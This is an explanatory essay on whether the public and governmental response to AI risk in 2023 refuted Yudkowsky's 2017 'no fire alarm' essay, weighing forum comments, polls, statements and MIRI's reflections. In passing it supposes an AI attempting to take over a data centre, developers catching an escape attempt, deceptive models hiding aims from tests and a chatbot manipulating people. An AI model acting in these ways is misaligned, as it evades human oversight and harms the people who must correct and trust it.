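# Did 2023 refute the claim that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence? The verdicts of AI risk writers

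## What did the 2017 essay say, and what happened in 2023?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. By 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had been warning for years that an AGI whose goals differ from ours could kill everyone. Work on preventing that by giving AI systems goals their makers would endorse is called alignment. In October 2017, when researchers disagreed by decades about when AGI would be built, Yudkowsky published an essay titled "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He predicted that no event before AGI itself would make it socially safe to treat AGI as an emergency.

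OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the following year scientists, company heads and legislators began to speak publicly about AI causing human extinction. Some readers of the essay thought this looked like the alarm that Yudkowsky had ruled out. Others, who took the danger just as seriously, thought the year had supported his claim. Few of these readers gave an explicit verdict on the essay, and many of the verdicts are forum comments rather than articles.

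### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Smoke began to enter a room while students were filling out a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups of three unsuspecting students, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, though it grew thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who feigned apathy.

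These figures match Latané and Darley's paper, but Yudkowsky described the lone students and the actors as later variations, whereas the psychologists ran all three set-ups in one experiment. The samples were small. When alone, 18 of 24 students reported the smoke, and one of ten did beside the actors. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between lone students and groups of three. If each student in a group behaved as lone students do, at least one would report the smoke in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups. Someone did so in three of the eight groups.

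Yudkowsky's explanation was pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their worry because others, who are hiding theirs, look calm. Nobody wants to be the one who panics over nothing, so each student keeps a straight face while glancing at the other two, sees that they look calm, and goes back to the questionnaire. Latané and Steve Nida's 1981 review of bystander experiments fits this account. They found that when members of a group could see and hear one another, the chance that anyone helped was lower than when a person was alone. They found no such drop when people knew that others were nearby but could not watch them.

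A fire alarm breaks the deadlock even though it is not good evidence of fire. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and there being an actual fire. Smoke from under a door is much stronger evidence, yet people who sit through smoke will get up for an alarm. He reasoned that if they had stayed because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate longer over the alarm than over the smoke. The alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows there is an alarm, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each person can then leave without losing face.

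School drills may also explain some of this behaviour, which slightly weakens the inference, and the AI researcher Katja Grace later disputed that real alarms work mainly in this way. Applied to AI, the metaphor still means an event that makes it common knowledge that AGI is near and that acting on this is socially acceptable.

### Three claims in one thesis

Yudkowsky denied that anything would turn signs of approaching AGI into an alarm, not that there would be signs. His thesis contains three claims that he did not number or name: an *agreed-sign claim*, a *permission claim* and a *response claim*. They need separating because a single year's events can count against one but not another.

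The agreed-sign claim is that no event before AGI will persuade everyone that AGI is near. Yudkowsky wrote that there would be "no unmistakable sign before then that everyone knows and agrees on", citing the history of invention. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that people say "fifty years" when they do not see how to do a thing, and that they feel much the same until they are very close to doing it. He also argued that the people who know most determine when an invention arrives, and that people with average knowledge find out later.

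These two cases were chosen because they are striking. They show that insiders can be this wrong this late, but not how often it happens.

Yudkowsky also expected dispute because people are bad at judging how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones people had most overrated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned much about chess but little about general intelligence. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo more seriously, and changed some of his views because of it, since the program, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had mastered the board game Go with fairly general methods. But he saw that nobody could settle the matter if others argued in public that Go had simply turned out easier than expected.

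He also thought that experts lacked the models of progress they would need to interpret a sign that AGI was near. At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, they tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new result raised the best Winograd score to about 70%, which didn't refute the prediction but made it look less safe.

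His second illustration was a 2017 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when all *occupations* could be automated, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Part of that gap may come from the questionnaire, since the second group first had to estimate when several particular jobs would be automated and may have felt bound to give a later date for all occupations. Even so, the gap is very large for two questions that mean nearly the same thing.

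The permission claim is about embarrassment. Yudkowsky wrote that there would never be a time before the end when people could see it was common knowledge that they could "talk about AGI being imminent, and take action and exit the building", and do so "without fear of looking stupid or frightened". This claim covers both talking and acting. In a burning building, people who can say "fire" without embarrassment will almost always leave too. But someone can easily say on television that AGI is close and dangerous, lose no standing by it, and go back to work building it.

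Yudkowsky allowed that people might become more willing to talk about AGI. He said Elon Musk had heaved a rock through the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without loss of standing, by tweeting about *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought more such episodes might follow. He also granted that the signs could become blatant enough, very soon before the end, for people to find it acceptable to say that AGI was perhaps ten years off. He still expected disagreement at that point, and added some forecasts about public panic and what the heads of major laboratories would be writing. But he flatly ruled out a signal that would get people to both talk and act without fear of looking foolish: "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period."

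It is not entirely clear what "exit the building" means for AI. In most of the 2017 essay, it means starting research on alignment. Elsewhere Yudkowsky left the action unspecified, calling it "policy P", whatever it would be right to do once AGI had an even chance of arriving within some number of years. By 2023 he was asking governments to shut down the largest AI projects everywhere. Readers who have research in mind will find far more action in 2023 than readers who have a shutdown in mind, which explains some of the disagreement over the essay.

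The response claim is that institutions which ignored earlier signs will not respond competently to later ones. Yudkowsky called this the law of continued failure. His example was a country that uses each person's nine-digit number, stored in plain text, as the password to their bank accounts and credit applications. Thieves then expose a hundred million of these numbers. He argued that the next shock will not make such a country "suddenly snap into doing things intelligently", because a country capable of that would not have built the system. For AI, this means that authorities who dismissed the subject in 2017 would probably mishandle a clearer warning too.

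He allowed one exception, for systems that already do most of the important things right and fail in only a step or two. The law is a rule of thumb. He supported it with the password story rather than a survey of how governments have behaved after disasters, so it has less evidence behind it than the agreed-sign claim. The two claims are also independent, because everyone could agree that a sign meant AGI was near and still respond badly.

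### An argument against waiting

In 2017, people who worried about AGI often heard that it was too far off for anyone to do useful work on it yet. Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who gave this reply was committed to waiting for some later event that showed AGI was coming, and starting then. He had found nobody who could describe the event, argue convincingly for how many years would remain after it, and say which projects should begin only then. He borrowed a comparison from Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.

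The essay also has a test for readers who feel too uncertain to act. A reader who believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years imagines that everyone else on Earth believes the same, and believes it right and proper to respond in a particular way. If acting suddenly feels much easier, the reader was held back by waiting for other people to act, like the students in the smoke, rather than by doubt about the date.

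MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay with a line from its ending: "You can either act despite that, or not act." Yudkowsky thought that those who did not act would at best start too late to help much. He had seen similar delays among MIRI's early donors, where people who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to give next year when that year arrived. He suggested that anyone who meant to take up alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best scheme they could devise now, and publish it, however bad.

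The advice not to wait for an alarm does not depend on the forecast that none would come. Yudkowsky argued that if common knowledge did arrive, many other people would already be doing the work, and anyone who had waited would have missed the years when one more person would have helped most. Someone could therefore think that an alarm rang in 2023 and still think that people were right not to wait for it.

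### Fire alarms and warning shots

Writers on AI risk often use "fire alarm" and "warning shot" interchangeably, and the confusion matters when they judge 2023. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, from AISafety.info, a team that writes introductory material on AI risk, ties fire alarms to high capability. A fire alarm occurs when a machine does something that people had agreed would mean AGI is close, even if nobody is harmed. Some people once proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as such milestones. Machines passed all three, but no general agreement followed that AGI was imminent.

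A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful act by an AI that shows the danger. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of a human-level AI that tries to take over a data centre but fails before it can do much damage. The term entered the AI safety literature in 2019, in an article by the researcher Paul Christiano. Some people use it for any AI-caused event that raises concern, while others use it only for events with disastrous results, such as mass death, which excludes an escape attempt that the developers catch in time.

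Definitions of the alarm also differ, more subtly, in what it is supposed to signal. The *Warning shot* page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a fire alarm as a sign that creates common knowledge that a technology actually poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Yudkowsky's alarm would signal that AGI is *near*. A scientist can believe that AGI would be dangerous without knowing when it will come, so an event could meet the forum's definition and fall well short of Yudkowsky's.

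Yudkowsky has since extended his reasoning to warning shots. He and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a page called *Will there be warning shots?* to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, they doubted that a frightening accident would serve as an alarm when milestones had not. They argued that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any accident that people survived would probably involve a much weaker system, and AI companies could draw whatever lesson suited them. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, a company might conclude that it had to hurry to build a better AI for defence.

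They cited COVID-19 as a large shock that, in their view, changed very little in another field. Many experts thought a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued around the world largely without restriction. They contrasted this with NASA, which lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire, traced the probable fault to particular wiring, and went on to land crews on the moon. The contrast fits the exception Yudkowsky made in 2017, because NASA was already close to having a working rocket when the fire happened. Their practical advice was the same as it had been eight years earlier, that people should prepare now and not count on a clear warning later.

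### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

The release of ChatGPT was the first event that later writers argued over. It gave anyone with a web browser access to a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the following May, traced growing concern about such models to that release. The worries ranged from misinformation and plagiarism to systems that might develop human-like abilities and use them maliciously. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

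Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one quickly. The laboratories were to use the time to work out shared safety protocols with independent experts, while other AI research could continue.

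The signatories cited concerns about propaganda, jobs and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The web page is dated 22 March, but the letter reached the press on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's count later passed 31,000.

Yudkowsky did not sign. His reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, appeared in *TIME* magazine the same day. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter was "asking for too little". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a falling ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, and the tracking of every specialised chip sold. He said states should be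 willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He added that friends had been telling people outside the industry about extinction risk, and that some of those people answered, more or less, that perhaps nobody should build AGI. After twenty years of trying to get people in the industry to take the matter seriously, he found this saner than the answers he was used to, and it gave him a little hope.

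On 1 May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. Hinton had done some of the basic research on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT, and he said he was leaving so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. He added that Google had acted responsibly. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he told the *New York Times*, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

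The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, it is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The signatories did not say when they expected AGI or ask for any particular measure.

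The organisers described their aims in language close to that of the 2017 essay. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they observed that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted the statement to overcome that obstacle and "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. A forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the Overton window. The organisers wanted common knowledge of who was worried, whereas Yudkowsky's fire alarm would have had to establish that AGI was close and that people could now act on it.

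On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted other states at Bletchley Park for a meeting on AI safety. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the meeting as the first of its kind. On the opening day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether people misused them or lost control of them. The words "extinction" and "artificial general intelligence" do not appear in the declaration. The governments undertook to build a shared scientific understanding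 of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024, but none undertook to limit what companies could train.

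## What is the case that 2023 refuted the essay?

Very few writers said outright that Yudkowsky's forecast had failed. The plainest verdict is in a 2023 EA Forum comment: "Looks to me like Yudkowsky was wrong and there was a fire alarm." The commenter added that they too could never have predicted in 2017 how mainstream AI risk would become. They gave no argument, and their evidence was the opinion poll discussed in the post they were replying to.

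### The 46% survey

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter reached the press, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned, if at all, they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 46% were concerned, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Another 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not at all concerned, and 13% were not sure.

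This was the last of three questions. YouGov had first asked the same people how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then whether they would support a six-month pause. The pause question told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". That could have influenced their answers about extinction, but it doesn't seem to have mattered much. In a second poll that month, with changes to the questionnaire, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. In November, YouGov put the question to 1,989 adults, and 43% were concerned.

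The wording is a bigger problem, because someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, but that it would be terrible if it did, could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". In YouGov's second poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April, 72% said that in their daily lives they worried little or not at all about AI.

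People who work on these risks had still expected less public concern. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce such risks, published *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), and MIRI was also surprised. Both were commenting on public opinion rather than judging the essay.

The 46% figure is weak evidence of a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because the question was about danger, not how near AGI is. Also, where people hide their worry from one another, a poll could give the same result before an alarm as after it. The students in Latané and Darley's smoky room, for example, may well have been worried, and would perhaps have admitted it on a confidential form.

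Publishing the poll result does change something, because readers learn that other people are worried too. The pause letter and the extinction statement probably had a much larger effect of the same kind, because the signers gave their names. If an alarm rang in 2023, these open statements are better evidence of it than the poll. One person replied to the commenter that the concern might last only about a year.

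### Barnett's case against an inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett (2023) made a much fuller case in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, which he posted on the EA Forum on 1 November, the day the Bletchley Park meeting opened. He argued against what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the usually unstated idea that society will do nothing serious about dangerous AI unless the people already worried about it achieve something extraordinary.

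His main example was a story that Marius Hobbhahn had published the year before. In it, someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets the news as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had replied that this was implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to a wave of others, while a virus made with AI would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year. Schubert gave no verdict on Yudkowsky's essay.

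Barnett thought that 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. He listed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, signed two days earlier, the British summit, the extinction statement, the pause letter, a hearing in Congress and the heavy press coverage of language models. All this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. If a chatbot could cause this much reaction, a system that had hurt people would presumably cause more.

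Barnett then quoted the essay at length, including the statement that there would be no fire alarm. He attacked the picture of the future that he saw behind it. As he understood Yudkowsky, AI would have no large, visible effects until the last moments before it took over. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had spoken of "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team has some deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and the AI's intelligence then explodes within weeks or hours. Society would have no reason to regulate AI in that world, because until the end it would be a matter for academics and hobbyists. Barnett now found this scenario very unlikely.

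He was right about part of the essay. Yudkowsky did give "a significant chunk of probability mass" to the possibility that outsiders would see little before AI's equivalent of Hiroshima, and ChatGPT was highly visible. But most of Yudkowsky's argument, including the claim that there would be no agreed sign, does not depend on that possibility. In the smoke experiment he describes, all the students could see the smoke. He expected visible signs that people would argue about, and sketched one future in which frightening results come out in public faster and faster while respected people still disagree.

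Barnett's evidence bears more directly on the response claim. He gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. A deceptive model behaves well in tests while hiding other aims. One possible requirement was to question a model after altering its internal settings. Another was to make many slightly different copies of a model, in the hope that an honest copy would expose the others.

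The commenter SammyDMartin, replying to Barnett, thought governments were already moving in this direction. The UK's new AI Safety Institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, although no one had yet observed a model that only pretended to share its makers' aims.

SammyDMartin also argued that officials had failed to act earlier because they had not understood evidence that looked obvious to specialists. Now that they did understand it, they would act on it, though not necessarily well. This is the best argument in the discussion against the law of continued failure. Someone who could see in 2021 how much AI would change the world, and who watched governments do nothing, might easily have concluded that governments were incapable. Yudkowsky took the same record of neglect as a sign of incompetence, which better evidence does not fix.

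Events up to November 2023 favour SammyDMartin a little. Yudkowsky had written that authorities who talked nonsense about AGI would by default still be "saying silly things later", and a government that sets out to test for deception is not being silly. But the institute had only announced its plans, and Barnett expected governments to make mistakes. He pointed to an American copyright law of 1998, which made it illegal to get round the digital locks on files even where the copying would have been lawful. By some accounts it discouraged research on cryptography around the world. He worried more about hasty, badly designed AI rules than about having none. If he was right to worry, humanity was paying attention, but the law of continued failure could still hold, because it is about competence. In another reply, Harrison Durland wanted to see how often such political talk had led to real action.

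Writers also disagreed about what had caused the change. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* attributes it mainly to the new language models, because of the timing, rather than to any special push by effective altruists. Ulrik Horn replied that years of funding and research by that movement might be part of why politicians were acting. Siebe Rozendal added that this groundwork had made it easier for people like Hinton and Bengio to read up on the arguments and be open about their concerns. These explanations are compatible. If ChatGPT had such an effect partly because people had spent years preparing the arguments, they were right not to wait for it, which supports Yudkowsky's practical advice even if his forecast was wrong.

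The forum commenter and Barnett are the only writers known to have named Yudkowsky or his essay and counted 2023 against the thesis. A user called JWS made a similar point in a reply to Barnett, without mentioning the essay. JWS wrote that some people had expected AI to improve too fast for any fire alarm, and that this assumption "isn't holding up too well".

### Alarms that people called at the time

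Other people used the phrase as events unfolded. In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It was noticeably more capable than ChatGPT and had a strange personality, with emotional outbursts and a tendency to take offence. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* argued that the chatbot had human-level intelligence, and suggested that its naive manner could be a good front for manipulating people.

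The post never mentions the 2017 essay, but its opening puts the author in the position of the students in Yudkowsky's example of a room filling with smoke. The author admits that shouting while everyone else is calm risks one's status. Having no status to lose, the author volunteers to be one of the "weirdos who panic when everyone else is calm", in the hope that more respectable people will follow. People don't apologise like this for leaving a building when a fire alarm is ringing, so the author was responding to signs of danger and trying to raise the alarm for others. Readers did not agree that the chatbot was a fire alarm, either. One said that it was about as good as anybody should have expected, and that nobody could yet use it to make clear why AI might end humanity. Another thought the alarm had been going off for years and that a lot of people had only now heard it.

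A similar exchange took place in March on LessWrong, a discussion site used by many people who worry about AI risk. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Leong (2023) shared the latest figures from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Ben Pace asked whether this was perhaps the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said did not exist, then immediately answered that it obviously was not, since most governments had never heard of Metaculus. Another user objected that an alarm keeps buzzing even if everyone in the room is deaf. Pace replied that people on LessWrong use the analogy specifically to refer to the alarm's effect.

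Pace read the essay correctly. In Yudkowsky's sense, a warning that nobody responds to is not an alarm, even if it is accurate. The other user's sense of the word is also ordinary English, and people who use it that way will find alarms throughout 2023.

AISafety.info is more careful than any of these. It reports that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as having some of the characteristics of an alarm, since it made the public more aware of what AI could do and a large increase in attention to safety followed. That claim is hard to dispute, but it is much weaker than saying that Yudkowsky was wrong.

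### A panic set off by a film

All of these writers could have made more of the essay's more specific forecasts, several of which look bad given the events of 2023. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that any general panic about AGI would come from terrible reasoning and match the real timetable only by coincidence. It would be "set off by a Hollywood movie, and focused on relatively trivial dangers". He included this forecast in a paragraph on what he expected regardless of the details, so it is fair to hold him to it.

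Critics of the AI risk movement thought there had been a panic. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, called 2023 and the first months of 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a medium or technology. The response to AI in 2023 easily meets that definition, but so would a sensible response to a real danger. It is hard to call it a general panic in the ordinary sense when nearly three-quarters of Americans told Rethink Priorities that AI worried them little or not at all from day to day.

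If the critics were right, Yudkowsky was wrong about both what would start people talking about the danger of AI and which danger they would talk about. ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain why so many people began to speak up in the spring of 2023. Films about murderous machines may have helped people imagine the danger, but they had been around for decades, so they can't explain the timing. And the danger people discussed was human extinction, which is far from trivial.

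If there was no panic, the forecast has not been tested, because Yudkowsky said only what a panic would be like if one came. But he pictured a public whose fears had nothing to do with progress in AI, and in 2023 public concern became apparent just after AI visibly improved. This weakens his support for the agreed-sign claim, because it shows that non-specialists can respond to a real advance. It does not refute the claim, which is about whether they would all draw the same conclusion about when AGI would arrive.

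### What the heads of the laboratories said

Yudkowsky also predicted that when AGI was one step away, the prestigious heads of major AI research groups would still be publishing articles calling it foolish to worry about the destruction of all life on Earth. They would tell readers not to let it distract them from "real, respectable concerns", such as loan-approval software that had absorbed human biases.

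Yet in May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. This is the most damaging fact in the case, because Yudkowsky saw eminent scientists who thought AGI was far off as a social barrier that only "pretty darned blatant" signs could overcome. By the summer of 2023, anyone who wanted to say in public that AI might kill everyone could cite Hinton, Bengio and the people in charge of building it. It is hard to see how saying so would still have made them look stupid in most company. This seriously weakened the part of the permission claim about talking, but not the part about acting, since the executives could sign and carry on with their work.

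Yann LeCun's public position partly supports the forecast. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He spent much of 2023 publicly dismissing the fear that AI would wipe people out. But he relied less on pointing to biased software than on arguing that existing systems were nowhere near human intelligence and that people could design later ones to be safe.

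The argument about biased software persisted, but it came mostly from critics of the industry, not from the people who run its laboratories. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a camp of reformers who worry about hiring systems that mark down women's résumés and about the contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. The camp's leading figures, including Safiya Umoja Noble and Cathy O'Neil, had been writing about such injustices for years.

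Well-qualified people also continued to dismiss the danger. In October, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) complained in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that commentators who should have known better were neglecting an elementary safety rule when they discussed AI. The rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. So Yudkowsky was right that respectable people would go on dismissing the danger, but largely wrong about which people would do so.

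Yudkowsky has two defences. The first is that he hedged, saying that he had made up part of the surrounding scenario to make it concrete and that it was implausibly specific. The second is that he wrote that the future might bring "more respectable luminaries like Stuart Russell openly coming on board", so the change of position by Hinton and Bengio does not contradict him. The chief executives are harder to reconcile with the essay, because he had expected people like them to be writing articles dismissing the risk.

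The other defence is about timing. Yudkowsky allowed that, "very soon before the end", it might become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away. By March 2023 people were saying so quite openly. Leong passed on Metaculus forecasts of about ten years for AGI and a little over two for a weaker version. If 2023 turns out to have been very soon before the end, Yudkowsky's exception covers this openness and some of the loss of embarrassment. If AGI takes decades, people were talking freely about short timelines much earlier than he thought they could. The same defence applies to his forecast about laboratory heads, since he set it at the moment when only the last piece was missing. It failed as a description of the three companies' leaders in 2023, but whether it failed as a forecast about the end depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows.

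### An AI that seems smart in conversation

The essay's clearest failure is a remark that Yudkowsky made almost in passing. He said leading scientists had already published their conditions for believing that AGI was imminent. They would believe it when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own jobs stopped feeling difficult, and when their AI's intelligence impressed them in ways that still felt magical. He described the last condition as the AI "seeming pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and equated that with the AI "actually being an AGI already". He meant that the sceptics were asking for a sign that could only come too late to be useful.

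Yudkowsky's essay equated an AI that seems pretty smart in conversation with AGI. ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, and GPT-4 more so, but neither was AGI, so the equation was wrong. One puzzled reader asked in the essay's comments whether ChatGPT was therefore an AGI already, or whether their own impression of it was wrong. Yudkowsky might reply that these systems could not hold a "truly sensible conversation", which he had elsewhere said sceptics would still find missing near the end. But seeming "pretty smart" is a much lower standard, and they had met it.

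So the sign came early enough to be a warning, and some people took it as one. Hinton gave up his old estimate of when machines would overtake people. A self-described layman, commenting on *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, had vaguely expected such abilities around 2050. This person shortened the estimate to within the decade after ChatGPT, and to five years after a few days of Bing's chatbot.

Another commenter there was unmoved, having expected about this much from GPT-4. Asked what would convince them that AGI had arrived, the commenter answered that by their own definition it would be the point at which "we're either dead or we've won", but that by some other people's definitions GPT-3, a model from 2020, was already a weak AGI. These people all took the danger seriously, yet they could not agree on whether a single chatbot meant five years, nothing new, or AGI of a sort already. Yudkowsky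 had predicted this kind of argument. His claim that there would be no agreed sign therefore survives the failure of the remark, but he loses the suggestion that the sceptics' conditions could be met only when it was too late.

Further down the thread under the survey, a commenter says that Yudkowsky admitted in a recent interview to having been "wrong about that". The error he reportedly admitted was expecting AI to skip the human level altogether, as the commenter had too. Instead, GPT-3 had seemed a bit less smart than the average person at what it did, and GPT-4 a bit smarter. A reader who has just seen the comment about the fire alarm could easily misread the admission as meaning that there had been one. The error does bear on the essay, since an AI that stays near the human level for a while gives people something to notice and time to talk about it. But Yudkowsky could concede it and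 still maintain that there had been no fire alarm.

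## What did Yudkowsky and his institute say they had misjudged?

Yudkowsky was mistaken to expect AI to skip the human level. In 2023 he also said he might have been wrong about people, and in January 2024 MIRI published a longer account of how 2023 had surprised its staff. Neither is known to have retracted the essay.

### "Maybe I assumed incorrectly"

Yudkowsky began 2023 with very little hope. In February he told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that ChatGPT itself was not smart enough to be dangerous, according to the *Full Transcript*. He hoped that progress would stall with that generation of models or the next, but did not expect it to. After the recording, one host, Ryan Sean Adams, wanted to refute some of what he had heard but admitted that he did not know enough to do so. He warned listeners not to play the episode unless they were ready for an existential crisis.

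By the end of March 2023, Yudkowsky had heard from friends that people outside the industry doubted whether anyone should build AGI, which surprised him and gave him a little hope. In the TIME article where he mentioned these reports, he wrote that many researchers inside the industry thought they were heading for a catastrophe, and that more of them dared to say so in private than in public. He said they kept working because they believed others would go on even if they quit.

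The contrast fits the smoke experiment fairly well. Someone who first hears about the danger from a friend is much like the student sitting alone, who has no calm companions to look at and usually reports the smoke. A researcher at an AI company is surrounded by calm colleagues. Yudkowsky could have predicted from his own 2017 argument that outsiders would take the news better than insiders, but he seems not to have done so.

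The day after the article appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Yudkowsky why he had written it, since governments were unlikely to sign a treaty restricting AI. Yudkowsky said he had thought so too, until friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to stopping. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he said. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." It now seemed foolish to him not to even try to say what ought to be done.

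Yudkowsky acknowledged that his evidence was second-hand. When Patel asked whether anyone in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they broadly understood the problem, he said no, and that he was relying on reports about ordinary people. Patel also asked whether it would be wiser to save the public's goodwill for a more capable model, perhaps GPT-6. Yudkowsky would not try to time it, because he did not know what GPT-5 would be able to do and thought that by then companies might have put AI into so many things that a halt would be harder. He had given much the same advice in 2017, when he told people not to put off their work until everyone else was ready.

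The surprise did not change what Yudkowsky expected governments to do. In a note dated 31 March that he added to the article, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die. He allowed that a lot of people might one day decide they did not want to die, in which case he thought a coalition of nuclear powers could enforce a halt even if some countries refused to join.

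An EA Forum user sent *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* to four friends who had nothing to do with AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought companies should slow down drastically if experts believed it possible. Another wanted safeguards and found the article overwrought. Neither laughed at the idea, but four friends of one user are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, as the user more or less said.

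The article also came up at a White House press briefing. Another reader compared the clip of the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which the authorities fail to take an approaching comet seriously. When someone in the thread said things seemed to be going at least a bit better than Yudkowsky had thought a month earlier, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed.

### "A little less bleak"

MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, reviewed the year in a strategy update, which listed three developments that had changed the institute's thinking. The first, which was bad news, was that GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT) and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. They now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas.

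The public and policymakers had also been "more receptive" to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected, and their responses had been fairly reasonable. The Overton window had moved too, including among machine learning researchers. Bourgon thought the extinction statement and the public statements by Hinton and Bengio had been pivotal.

Some of his evidence was weak. He mentioned the good reception of the Bankless interview and of the TIME article, which had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. The traffic shows that a great many people were curious, but some of them presumably visited the page to mock the article.

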